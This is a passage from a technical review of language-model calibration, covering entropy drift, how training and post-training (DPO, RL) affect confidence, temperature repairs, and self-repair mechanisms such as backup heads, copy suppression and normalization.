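The models can even have identical activations on the first question. For example, B could be A with extra neurons that stay at zero on that question and change its answers to some of the others. Every signal in A's forward pass on the first question would then have the same value in B, so none of these signals could show which model is calibrated.

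The same problem arises with a single model and two collections of text. With the same weights, a model may be calibrated on news articles and overconfident on legal contracts. Calibration depends on how the model's predictions relate to the outcomes, and each outcome is available only after the model has made its prediction.

### An internal estimate of correctness

The most plausible remaining proposal replaces calibration with something a network could compute on each prompt:

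1. Earlier layers estimate q, the probability that the favoured token is correct.
2. The network compares q with p, the probability it is about to give that token.
3. Late components raise the entropy when p is greater than q, and lower it when p is less than q.

The set point would be a gap of zero between p and q. Entropy could still be low after "The United States of" and high at the start of a story. Holding the gap at zero would produce good calibration only if q were accurate. If q were always 0.1 too high, the network would hold its confidence at the wrong level.

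The estimate q also has to contain information that p does not. If q were only a readout of p, the gap would always be zero and there would be nothing to correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies a related distinction from neuroscience to the confidence that models state in words. On a first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities, whereas on a second-order account, the model separately evaluates the quality of its answer.

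Several experiments have found information about correctness in models' activations. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights are fitted to predict whether answers are right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations after a model had read a question but before it had generated anything, using three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other kinds of factual question, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. When a model answered "I don't know", its probe score tended to be low.

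In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) measured how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the position of the activations along one direction correlated with this accuracy at 0.80, and a probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. A different probe explained 85% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. The directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04), so the information about accuracy was available but hardly affected stated confidence. Adding the stated-confidence direction to the activations raised the percentages the model reported, and subtracting it lowered them.

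Stated confidence differs from next-token probability, so this mismatch doesn't directly count against regulation of the output distribution. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) is more relevant because it compares signals in the activations with the probabilities the model gives to candidate answers. On reasoning problems, choosing the answer with the highest probability scored 55.1 on average. A linear probe scored 59.5, and the paper's full method, which follows the activations through the layers, scored 73.1. The probabilities did much better on factual questions. On VitaminC, which asks whether a passage supports a claim, they scored 65.1 and the full method scored 67.1.

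If a network fully adjusted its probabilities to match its internal information about correctness, a researcher should gain little by also reading its activations. The gap on reasoning problems suggests that much of this information does not reach the output. An entropy neuron could use this information to lower confidence in an answer that is probably wrong, but not to reorder the answers.

A linear probe also doesn't show that the network uses the signal, and the signal isn't always linear. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes became less accurate when GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, used its highest reasoning setting. At that setting, a linear probe scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 64% of the time, compared with 76% for a small neural network and 50% for guessing. A single neuron would miss part of that information unless earlier layers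 had converted it to a linear form.

These experiments also differ from the proposal because they concern whole answers, whereas entropy neurons act on every token, including commas and the beginnings of words. A direct test would move the activations along a correctness direction before the last layer, then check whether the entropy neurons respond and whether the entropy changes in the expected direction. It would also have to vary p while holding q constant, because a network that only converts q into a level of confidence is not correcting anything.

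### The loop across generated tokens

A model reads its own output as it generates text, which could let it correct confidence that drifted during earlier predictions. One example involves sampling temperature, which the decoder (the program that picks tokens from the model's probabilities) applies after the last layer. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the model has no direct access to this setting and can detect it only from the text it has already produced.

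The loop provides little information about calibration. When a model reads existing text, the next token shows whether its last prediction was right, and later positions could in principle use a record of such errors. But when it generates text at temperature 1, the next token is drawn from its own distribution, so it picks a token to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 about 80% of the time, even if a human writer would rarely choose that token.

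If the loop held entropy near a set point, entropy in generated text should stay steady or return after it changes. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that it rose. They compared a model's loss on human text with the entropy of its own generations, which would be equal if the model were perfectly accurate. They reported both as perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely tokens, calculated by raising e to the average in nats. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on generated text, a difference of about 0.95 nats per token. Three other models showed the same pattern.

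Small errors can accumulate into a large drift. Braverman and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between entropy and loss, and this bound grows with the square root of the text's length. Over 1,000 tokens, an average error on the order of a thousandth of a nat per token makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything.

Larger models have much the same problem. Cao and colleagues had models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy in generated text kept rising. Their fitted trends imply that making a model ten times larger reduces this miscalibration by only about 11% on articles and stories, and by about 50% on code.

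They suggest that rare tokens cause the drift. A model must give some probability to tokens it has hardly seen, and when it generates one, the unfamiliar context makes the next predictions worse. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but raised the loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

The drift can also go downwards. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) generated text with the smallest GPT-2, allowing only the k most probable tokens at each step. As the text went on, it became more predictable and fell into repetition when k was small, but became less predictable and eventually incoherent when k was large. Arora and colleagues saw entropy collapse when GPT-2 XL always chose the most probable token. A set point in the weights should have opposed drift in either direction, at least while it was small.

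Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, report something closer to a return to a set point. They sampled from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities added up to 0.9, and tracked the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy. The branching factor usually fell as Llama models wrote. Prompts with different amounts of information gave different starting values, but the values mostly converged by the end. When the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 generated tokens with random ones, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued.

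This experiment changed the context, as Liu and colleagues' switch between articles did. After random tokens, high entropy is a reasonable prediction, and it should fall as the model adds text that is easier to continue. Entropy also fell in the undisturbed runs, so the fall after the random tokens may be the same decline starting again. Evidence for a set point would also require entropy to rise after being pushed below that point. In repetitive text, entropy tends to fall further instead, because each repetition makes the next one more likely.

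Yang and colleagues found a fall where Cao and colleagues found a rise. Both groups tested Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the choice of decoder seems to explain the difference. Removing the least probable tenth of each distribution removes the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the drift.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model restores a fixed entropy as it writes. They are weaker evidence against the proposal about p and q, because its target changes with the context. If generated text becomes incoherent, a good estimate of correctness falls and entropy should rise. Each prediction could then be well adjusted to its context while the text as a whole drifted away from human writing.

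A decoder can supply the missing regulation. Mirostat, an algorithm by Basu and colleagues, sets a target for surprise, which is −log₂ p of the chosen token. After each token, it subtracts the target from the observed surprise and uses the difference to adjust k, the number of most probable tokens allowed at the next step. If the target is 3 bits and a token has a surprise of 5, the algorithm lowers k. This kept average surprise close to the target for targets below about 5 bits. It could not reach higher targets because GPT-2's unrestricted text averaged about 5 bits and the algorithm can only remove improbable tokens.

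## How training produces calibration

Mirostat corrects surprise while a model generates text. Training uses a similar feedback loop to adjust the model's weights. At each step, the model predicts the tokens of an existing text, the training program compares those predictions with the actual tokens, and gradient descent changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. If this process brings confidence into line with accuracy, the finished network can be calibrated without measuring its own confidence.

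### The derivative of the loss

Suppose we multiply all of a model's logits by a factor b, which is the same as setting the temperature to 1/b. If token y comes next, the loss is

L(b) = −b z_y + ln Σ_i exp(b z_i)

Differentiating with respect to b and averaging over many predictions gives, at b = 1,

dL/db = E[ Σ_i p_i z_i − z_y ]

The sum is the model's expected logit, the average logit the next token would have if tokens occurred as often as the model predicts. The other term is the logit of the token that did occur. A positive derivative means the model is overconfident on average and a smaller b would reduce the loss. The second derivative is the variance of the logits, which is never negative, so any minimum of the loss is the global one. At the minimum, the derivative is zero and no global change in confidence reduces the loss.

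The condition simplifies because each z_i equals ln p_i plus a constant shared by every token. The constant cancels, so the expression in brackets becomes −ln p_y − H. The derivative is therefore the average loss minus the average entropy, and the two are equal at the minimum.

Suppose a model gives its first, second and third choices logits of 4, 2 and 0 on 1,000 prompts. Their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the expected logit is 3.70. If the choices are right 867, 117 and 16 times, the average correct logit is also 3.70 and the derivative is zero. If they are right 700, 200 and 100 times, the average correct logit is 3.20.

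| Factor b | Probability of first choice | Expected logit | Average correct logit | Derivative | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 3.70 | 3.20 | +0.50 | 0.943 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 3.49 | 3.20 | +0.29 | 0.841 |
| 0.53 | 0.68 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0.00 | 0.807 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 2.64 | 3.20 | −0.56 | 0.880 |

Gradient descent finds the best factor by using the derivative to adjust b. If each step subtracts the derivative from b, b goes from 1 to 0.50, then to 0.55, 0.52 and 0.54, and settles at 0.53.

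Multiplying the learned vectors γ and β of a transformer's final normalization by b multiplies the logits by b, even though the model has no single weight called b. Training can therefore adjust overall confidence in any model of this kind, with or without entropy neurons. Weight decay and the randomness of training can leave a small error.

Training meets both premises of the argument for a set point. The gap between loss and entropy measures the deviation, and the weight updates push that gap towards its target of zero. Measuring the gap requires comparing the model's predictions with the true next token, so the correction stops when training ends.

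### Errors that cancel

The condition concerns an average, so a model can satisfy it and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens in 1,000 legal contracts and 1,000 news articles.

| Text | Lead of the favoured token (logits) | Confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 2 | 88.1% | 78.1% | +0.20 |
| News | 1 | 73.1% | 93.1% | −0.20 |

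The contributions cancel, so no single temperature can reduce the total loss. The expected calibration error is still 0.15.

To correct both errors, training needs a component that changes confidence in contracts but not in news. An entropy neuron could do this job if its activation n depended on the kind of text. If the neuron shrinks all the logits by a small fraction proportional to n, training stops changing its strength when, approximately,

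E[ n · (−ln p_y − H) ] = 0

This means that loss equals entropy on average across the contexts where the neuron is active, with more weight on those where it is most active. Neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small is active when the model copies. Training could have set the neuron's strength from the errors the model made while copying. The trained network would then need only the copying cue to hedge, and would not have to measure excess confidence during the forward pass.

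### Local loss optimality

A model is fully calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level. Nakkiran and colleagues consider adjustments that raise or lower the weight of a model's top answer by an amount that depends on its confidence. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no such adjustment lowers its loss, and prove that this holds if and only if the model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated.

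Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence to 60% in those cases reduces the average loss on whether the top answer is right from 0.696 to 0.673 nats, so the model was not locally loss-optimal. The adjustment uses only the model's confidence, p, so it doesn't need q, the separate estimate of correctness that an internal regulator would compare with p.

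Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining produces a locally loss-optimal model, because the network will already have learned any adjustment that is easy to learn and lowers the loss. Their theorem does not prove this, but they cite a proof of a weaker version. When an answer has several tokens, the network must start adjusting at the first token, so it needs information about how likely it is to end up giving each answer. They prove that a small circuit with this information could compute the adjusted probabilities, but not that training would find the circuit.

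Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar derivative for whole responses. They take the set A of responses whose probability exceeds a threshold, multiply those probabilities by s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1. At s = 1,

dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A)

where p̂(A) is the total probability that the model gives to these responses and p(A) is their share of the training distribution. If the model gives them 0.6 and their share is 0.5, a smaller s lowers the loss. This condition is also weaker than a low ECE, because it uses a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues use the result to argue that base models will make factual errors, because a calibrated model has to spread probability over guesses about facts that it could not learn, such as obscure birthdays.

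### Tests on base models

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) come close to testing the derivative condition directly. They fitted one temperature to each of 45 pretrained models, with 7 million to 73 billion parameters, on some web texts from August 2026 and measured the loss on others. The largest improvement was about 0.0004 bits per byte, or 0.04% of that model's loss. For several models, the fitted temperature made the loss slightly worse.

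More flexible corrections, such as a separate scaling factor for every token in the vocabulary, helped more but still reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. This is what we would expect if training removes global confidence errors almost completely and finer errors less thoroughly. In the 23 Pythia and Qwen models, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the most probable next token was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points.

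A model with an internal regulator could pass these tests too. The tests show that training leaves almost no global error in confidence, but not how the trained network avoids it.

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions about whole answers from their theory:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Reinforcement learning and preference training can break calibration, because they do not minimize cross-entropy.
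- Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, can break calibration because the model can't foresee its answer.

The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

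Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one comparison, a Mistral 7B model stayed fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning on example answers, which uses cross-entropy, but its calibration became much worse after the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO).

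Base models that used chain of thought on mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50 attempts reached a different one. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where this prediction was easier, as the theory implies.

The theory may also explain why Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers were overconfident. Developers of classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy after the loss on new images starts to rise, while developers of language models usually stop before that point.

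### Calibration during training

If training maintains calibration, it should do so for text like the training data but not necessarily for other text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tracked models trained on text generated from formal grammars. Their calibration error on new text from the same grammars fell as training went on.

In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) found that GPT-2 models trained from several random starting points began cautious and relatively well calibrated. In later phases of training, their confidence rose while their calibration worsened, especially on text that differed from the training data. Durai concludes that the final version of a model is not always the most reliable.

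The worsening of calibration on unfamiliar text fits the idea that training produces calibration, because the loss is computed only on training text. Any worsening on familiar text would need another explanation, such as overfitting, where the model becomes confident about details of its training text that do not recur. Confidence that keeps rising past the calibrated level is also evidence against a set point that forms early and stays fixed.

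### After post-training

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and some of its methods use a different objective. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. In the table, a confident error is a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.95.

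| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, but this accounts for less than half of the increase in ECE. The chat format explains some of the rest. When Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors, so the change in the weights also contributes.

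They trace the problem partly to the DPO objective, whose loss for one pair of responses is

−ln σ(βΔ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), β is a positive constant, and Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ, so training can always reduce the loss by increasing Δ.

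The cross-entropy loss on a single example, −ln p, also keeps falling until p reaches 1. In ordinary text, similar contexts have different continuations, so other examples push p back down. Preference data often lacks these opposing examples. If 70% of raters prefer response A and the data includes every vote, the margin settles at βΔ = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the data lists the pair only once, with A as the winner, no opposing vote limits the margin. Even the 0.85 margin would reflect what people prefer, not how often a response is correct.

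Xiao and colleagues call the result preference collapse, in which a model favours one response more strongly than people do. They argue that the same thing happens on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

Rewards for correct answers can also favour overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that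 the entropy of a response's first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning, mainly because of training examples with high rewards.

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model with Dolly, a version fine-tuned on instructions and answers. On questions about cause and effect, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.13 to 0.36 after fine-tuning, and the entropy fell from 1.32 to 0.92 nats. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning tended to make probability-based confidence scores too high relative to the quality of the answers. The choice of loss is only part of the explanation, because fine-tuning calibrates a model to the fine-tuning examples, which may be few or unlike the test questions.

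### Repairing calibration

If post-training mainly multiplies the logits by too large a factor, a single temperature should correct most of the resulting overconfidence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, fitted a temperature without using correct answers. They chose it partly to match the tuned model's confidence to its base model's, and partly to match how each model's support for its answer developed through the layers. Expected calibration error fell from 10.8% to 2.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.7% to 2.4% in Qwen2.5 14B and from 23.8% to 5.2% in Gemma 3 27B.

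When the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer, their predictions developed similarly through the layers, but the tuned model ended up more confident. Their predictions diverged sharply at a middle layer when they chose different answers. Post-training therefore does more than change the temperature, although adjusting the temperature can correct most of the calibration error on one kind of question.

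A temperature fitted to one kind of data can worsen calibration on another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, where its ECE was 0.178. A temperature fitted to similar questions lowered the ECE to 0.022, but one fitted to general instructions and answers raised it to 0.251.

Other fixes change the model's weights. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions from the relevant subject, which cut the ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. When Jin and colleagues adapted this method to general training data and tested it on multiple-choice questions, the ECE stayed at 17% or higher in all four models. Jin and colleagues' own method adjusts the training loss to increase entropy while still fitting the correct answers. It lowered the ECE in all four models, for example from 17.8% to 10.5%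 in the Llama model.

Huang and colleagues instead capped the DPO margin, with a lower cap where the starting model was uncertain. After eight passes over the data, Mistral 7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap, compared with 2,409 under ordinary DPO. However, the ECE under the capped objective rose from 0.279 after the first pass to 0.363 after the tenth. The cap limited overconfidence by removing the incentive to keep widening the margin, but it did not push the model back toward calibration.

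### No set point, or one that moved

Confidence rises during post-training and stays high. This may mean that nothing inside the model holds confidence near a set point, or that post-training moved the set point, as a fever raises the temperature the body maintains.

A single temperature could restore calibration whether post-training enlarged the logits directly or raised the confidence level that a regulator maintains, so its success fits both readings. Temperatures fitted to one kind of data don't transfer to others, which is evidence against a single new set point for all text but not against one that varies with context.

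Du and colleagues appear to have published the only comparison of entropy neurons before and after post-training, and they found the neurons' output weights nearly unchanged. They also trained probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to separate true statements from false ones. On the instruction-tuned version, the accuracy of these probes ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of probes trained on that version. Post-training preserved both a signal about truth and the neurons that could adjust confidence, yet instruction-tuning still made Llama 3.1 8B badly overconfident in Huang and colleagues' tests.

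This is some evidence against a strong regulator that compares confidence with an estimate of correctness. But a signal about statements in the prompt may differ from an estimate of whether the next token is right, and post-training could have changed the connection between that signal and the entropy neurons.

A researcher could test whether post-training moved a set point or whether no set point exists by raising and lowering confidence in a middle layer of both the base model and the tuned model. If post-training moved a set point, each model's confidence should return to its original level after either change, and that level should be higher in the tuned model. If there is no set point, neither model's confidence should reliably return to its original level.

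Until someone runs that experiment, the training account is stronger because it explains why base models are calibrated, why a new objective disturbs their calibration and why repairs depend on the data. It doesn't require a set point inside the network, but it doesn't rule one out, since training could build a mechanism that corrects confidence during a forward pass if the mechanism lowered the loss.

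Such a mechanism would help only against disturbances that occur during training, and most models never lose an attention head or a neuron during training. Models trained with dropout are an exception. Dropout removes random parts of their internal signals at every training step, so they could have learned to offset the damage.

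## What is restored when part of a model is removed

The first detailed case of self-repair came from GPT-2 Small, a model trained with dropout. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) traced how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

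### Backup heads

Three attention heads in layers 9 and 10, called name mover heads, do most of the final step, which is to attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name to predict. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

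They then looked for heads that directly affected the logits in the damaged model. The eight with the most influence are called backup name mover heads. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the wrong name.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups contribute. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on the study's sentences, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the undamaged run lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups cause part of the recovery. This drop is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other components probably cancel some of their extra output.

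Gong and colleagues also checked whether the backups respond to any damage of this size. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal caused and in how much it changed the output. Their method ranks heads by how much more important they become after other heads are removed. It ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time after the name movers were removed, but 40% of the time, no better than guessing, after the matched sets were removed.

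A mechanism that held the logit difference near a set point should respond to a loss from any source, so this result favours backup components for a particular job. The comparison is imperfect because Gong and colleagues matched the damage left after compensation, and removing the name movers probably caused a larger initial loss. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) instead matched the size of the disturbance at the point of ablation. In that vision model, too, compensation depended on what the removed block had computed rather than on the size of the change.

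### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had trained GPT-2 to work with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover head increased during fine-tuning on the name task, and suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads were responsible.

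McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole layer of attention heads or one MLP at the last position by replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They recorded the logit of the token the undamaged model favoured, relative to the average logit across the vocabulary.

In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the favoured token, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

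To measure compensation across all prompts, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared the total with the direct effect of the ablated layer. Compensation was incomplete at every layer after layer 13 of 32. The 70% recovery mentioned at the start of this report applies to the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. A straight line relating lost effect to compensation fit best at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variation.

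The compensation at layer 23, the most regular in the study, came almost entirely from late MLPs. These MLPs lower the logit of the favoured token in the undamaged model, and they lower it less after an ablation. Very little of the compensation came from other attention heads.

### Suppression that disappears with its target

McGrath and colleagues use two toy circuits to show why an ablation alone cannot distinguish a backup from a suppressor. In both circuits, an earlier component adds 5 to the favoured token's logit. In the first, a later component always subtracts whatever the earlier one adds, so the total is 0 with or without the ablation. In the second, the later component adds 5 only when the earlier one is ablated, so the total is 5 either way. To tell the circuits apart, a researcher has to look at what the later component does in the undamaged model.

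Wang and colleagues had already found two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of the right name, and speculated that they help the model hedge. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), on ordinary web text. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
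2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which helps "war".

McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except these steps, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

Copy suppression produces self-repair because the head attends to a token only if the model is already predicting it. If an ablation removes the name movers, the heads that predict "Mary" by copying it, the copy suppression head suppresses "Mary" less, so the score for "Mary" falls by less than the name movers had contributed. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the name task. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which, unlike the suppressing heads, attend more to "Mary" after the name movers are removed.

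Both kinds of head react to the name movers' output. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of that output that raises the logit of the right name, but only from the signal that the later heads use to decide where to attend. This hardly changed the response of most backup heads. The backups therefore respond mostly to something else that the name movers write, and don't seem to track how strongly the model predicts the name, as a regulator of that prediction would have to.

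How strongly a suppressing head acts depends partly on the prediction, so one head can compensate for another. If head 10.7 is missing, the stream predicts the copied token more strongly, and the second suppressing head, 11.10, suppresses it more. Copy suppression can therefore oppose increases as well as decreases, like a regulator. But it acts only on tokens that have already occurred, and the evidence doesn't show that it returns their logits to a particular level. A component that subtracts a share of every copied prediction would behave the same way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition already exists in the undamaged model.

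### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs outside narrow tasks. They ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. They measured the logit of the token that came next in the text, then repeated the experiment in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama 7B.

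Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so each head's self-repair was averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete.

The amount restored differed greatly between tokens, which the averages do not show. Changes later in the model sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so that the correct token's logit was higher without the head. For some heads, such as head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect barely predicted the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70%", fits the results.

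Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, even though no other head or neuron receives their output. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer of this model, so only the final normalization comes after the last heads.

### Repair by normalization

Let z be the logit of the correct token, relative to the vocabulary's average, and D the part of it that comes directly from one last-layer head. Suppose the head's output becomes zero. If the normalization's denominator stayed the same, the logit would fall to z − D. But the denominator changes from S to S′, so the new logit is

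z′ = (S / S′) · (z − D)

The change due to the normalization is therefore

(S / S′ − 1) · (z − D)

This rearranges a formula that Rushing and Nanda derive and ignores LayerNorm's learned shift. It is positive when the stream gets shorter and the remaining logit is positive.

The change in length depends on the angle between the head's output and the rest of the stream, as it does for neurons that write into the null space. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 3. If they are perpendicular, the stream has length 10.44 with the head and 10 without it, so S/S′ is 1.044. The next table applies the formula to a head that changes the correct token's logit by 1.

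| Case | S/S′ | Original logit | Head removed, old denominator | Head removed, new denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perpendicular to the rest | 1.04 | 10 | 9 | 9.40 |
| Output partly aligned with the rest (cosine 0.5) | 1.18 | 10 | 9 | 10.61 |
| Output partly opposed to the rest (cosine −0.5) | 0.89 | 10 | 9 | 8.00 |
| Perpendicular; correct token below average | 1.04 | −4 | −5 | −5.22 |
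| Perpendicular; head had lowered the logit | 1.04 | 10 | 11 | 11.48 |

In the first row, rescaling restores 0.40 of the lost logit. In the second, it restores more than the head contributed, which is one way overcorrection can happen. In the other three rows, it makes the change in the logit larger. The last row is the most relevant to a set point because the logit rises there, and the normalization amplifies that rise, whereas a regulator would oppose a rise as well as a fall.

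Rushing and Nanda suggest that repair is common because components that support the same prediction tend to write in similar directions. Removing one of them shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore its length. Even a small change matters, because a head's direct effect is often only about 1 logit, and a ratio of 1.02 widens a 10-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2.

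A restored logit can also be misleading, because a token's probability can fall while its logit rises. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 9 after the ablation, a rival has 11, and these are the only plausible tokens. The correct token then has a probability of 11.9%. A ratio of 1.044 raises its logit to 9.40, which counts as self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's measure. But the same ratio raises the rival's logit to 11.48, so the correct token's probability falls to 11.0%.

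To estimate how much repair the normalization causes, Rushing and Nanda divided its contribution on each token by the head's direct effect. Some ratios were extreme, so they set negative values to 0% and values above 100% to 100%. The average was about 30% across many layers. They treat this figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 30% figure. First, it counts negative values as zero, which raises the average. If the normalization restored 60% of the effect on half the tokens and added 60% to the loss on the rest, the true average would be zero, but this method would give 30%. Second, the paper describes the figure as 30% of self-repair in some places and 30% of the direct effect in others. If a head contributes 1 logit and the model recovers 0.5 logits, 30% of the direct effect is 0.3 logits, which is 60% of the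 self-repair.

Normalization explains much less in the name task. When Gong and colleagues kept all the normalization denominators at their values from the undamaged model, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their growth in importance.

Softmax can cause a similar passive recovery inside an attention head, according to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). A head's attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose it gives weights of 0.45 to each of two tokens that carry the same information and 0.10 to a third. If a researcher blocks attention to the first token, the second token's weight rises to 0.82, so the total weight on that information falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. This happens without any mechanism that detects the loss.

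### Neurons that stop opposing

Rushing and Nanda also looked for individual neurons behind the late MLP suppression that McGrath and colleagues found. They ablated a head just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M and identified the neuron that restored the most on each token. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure.

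A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, on more than 40% of the tokens examined the top neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for restoration on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, and many of these changes cancelled out.

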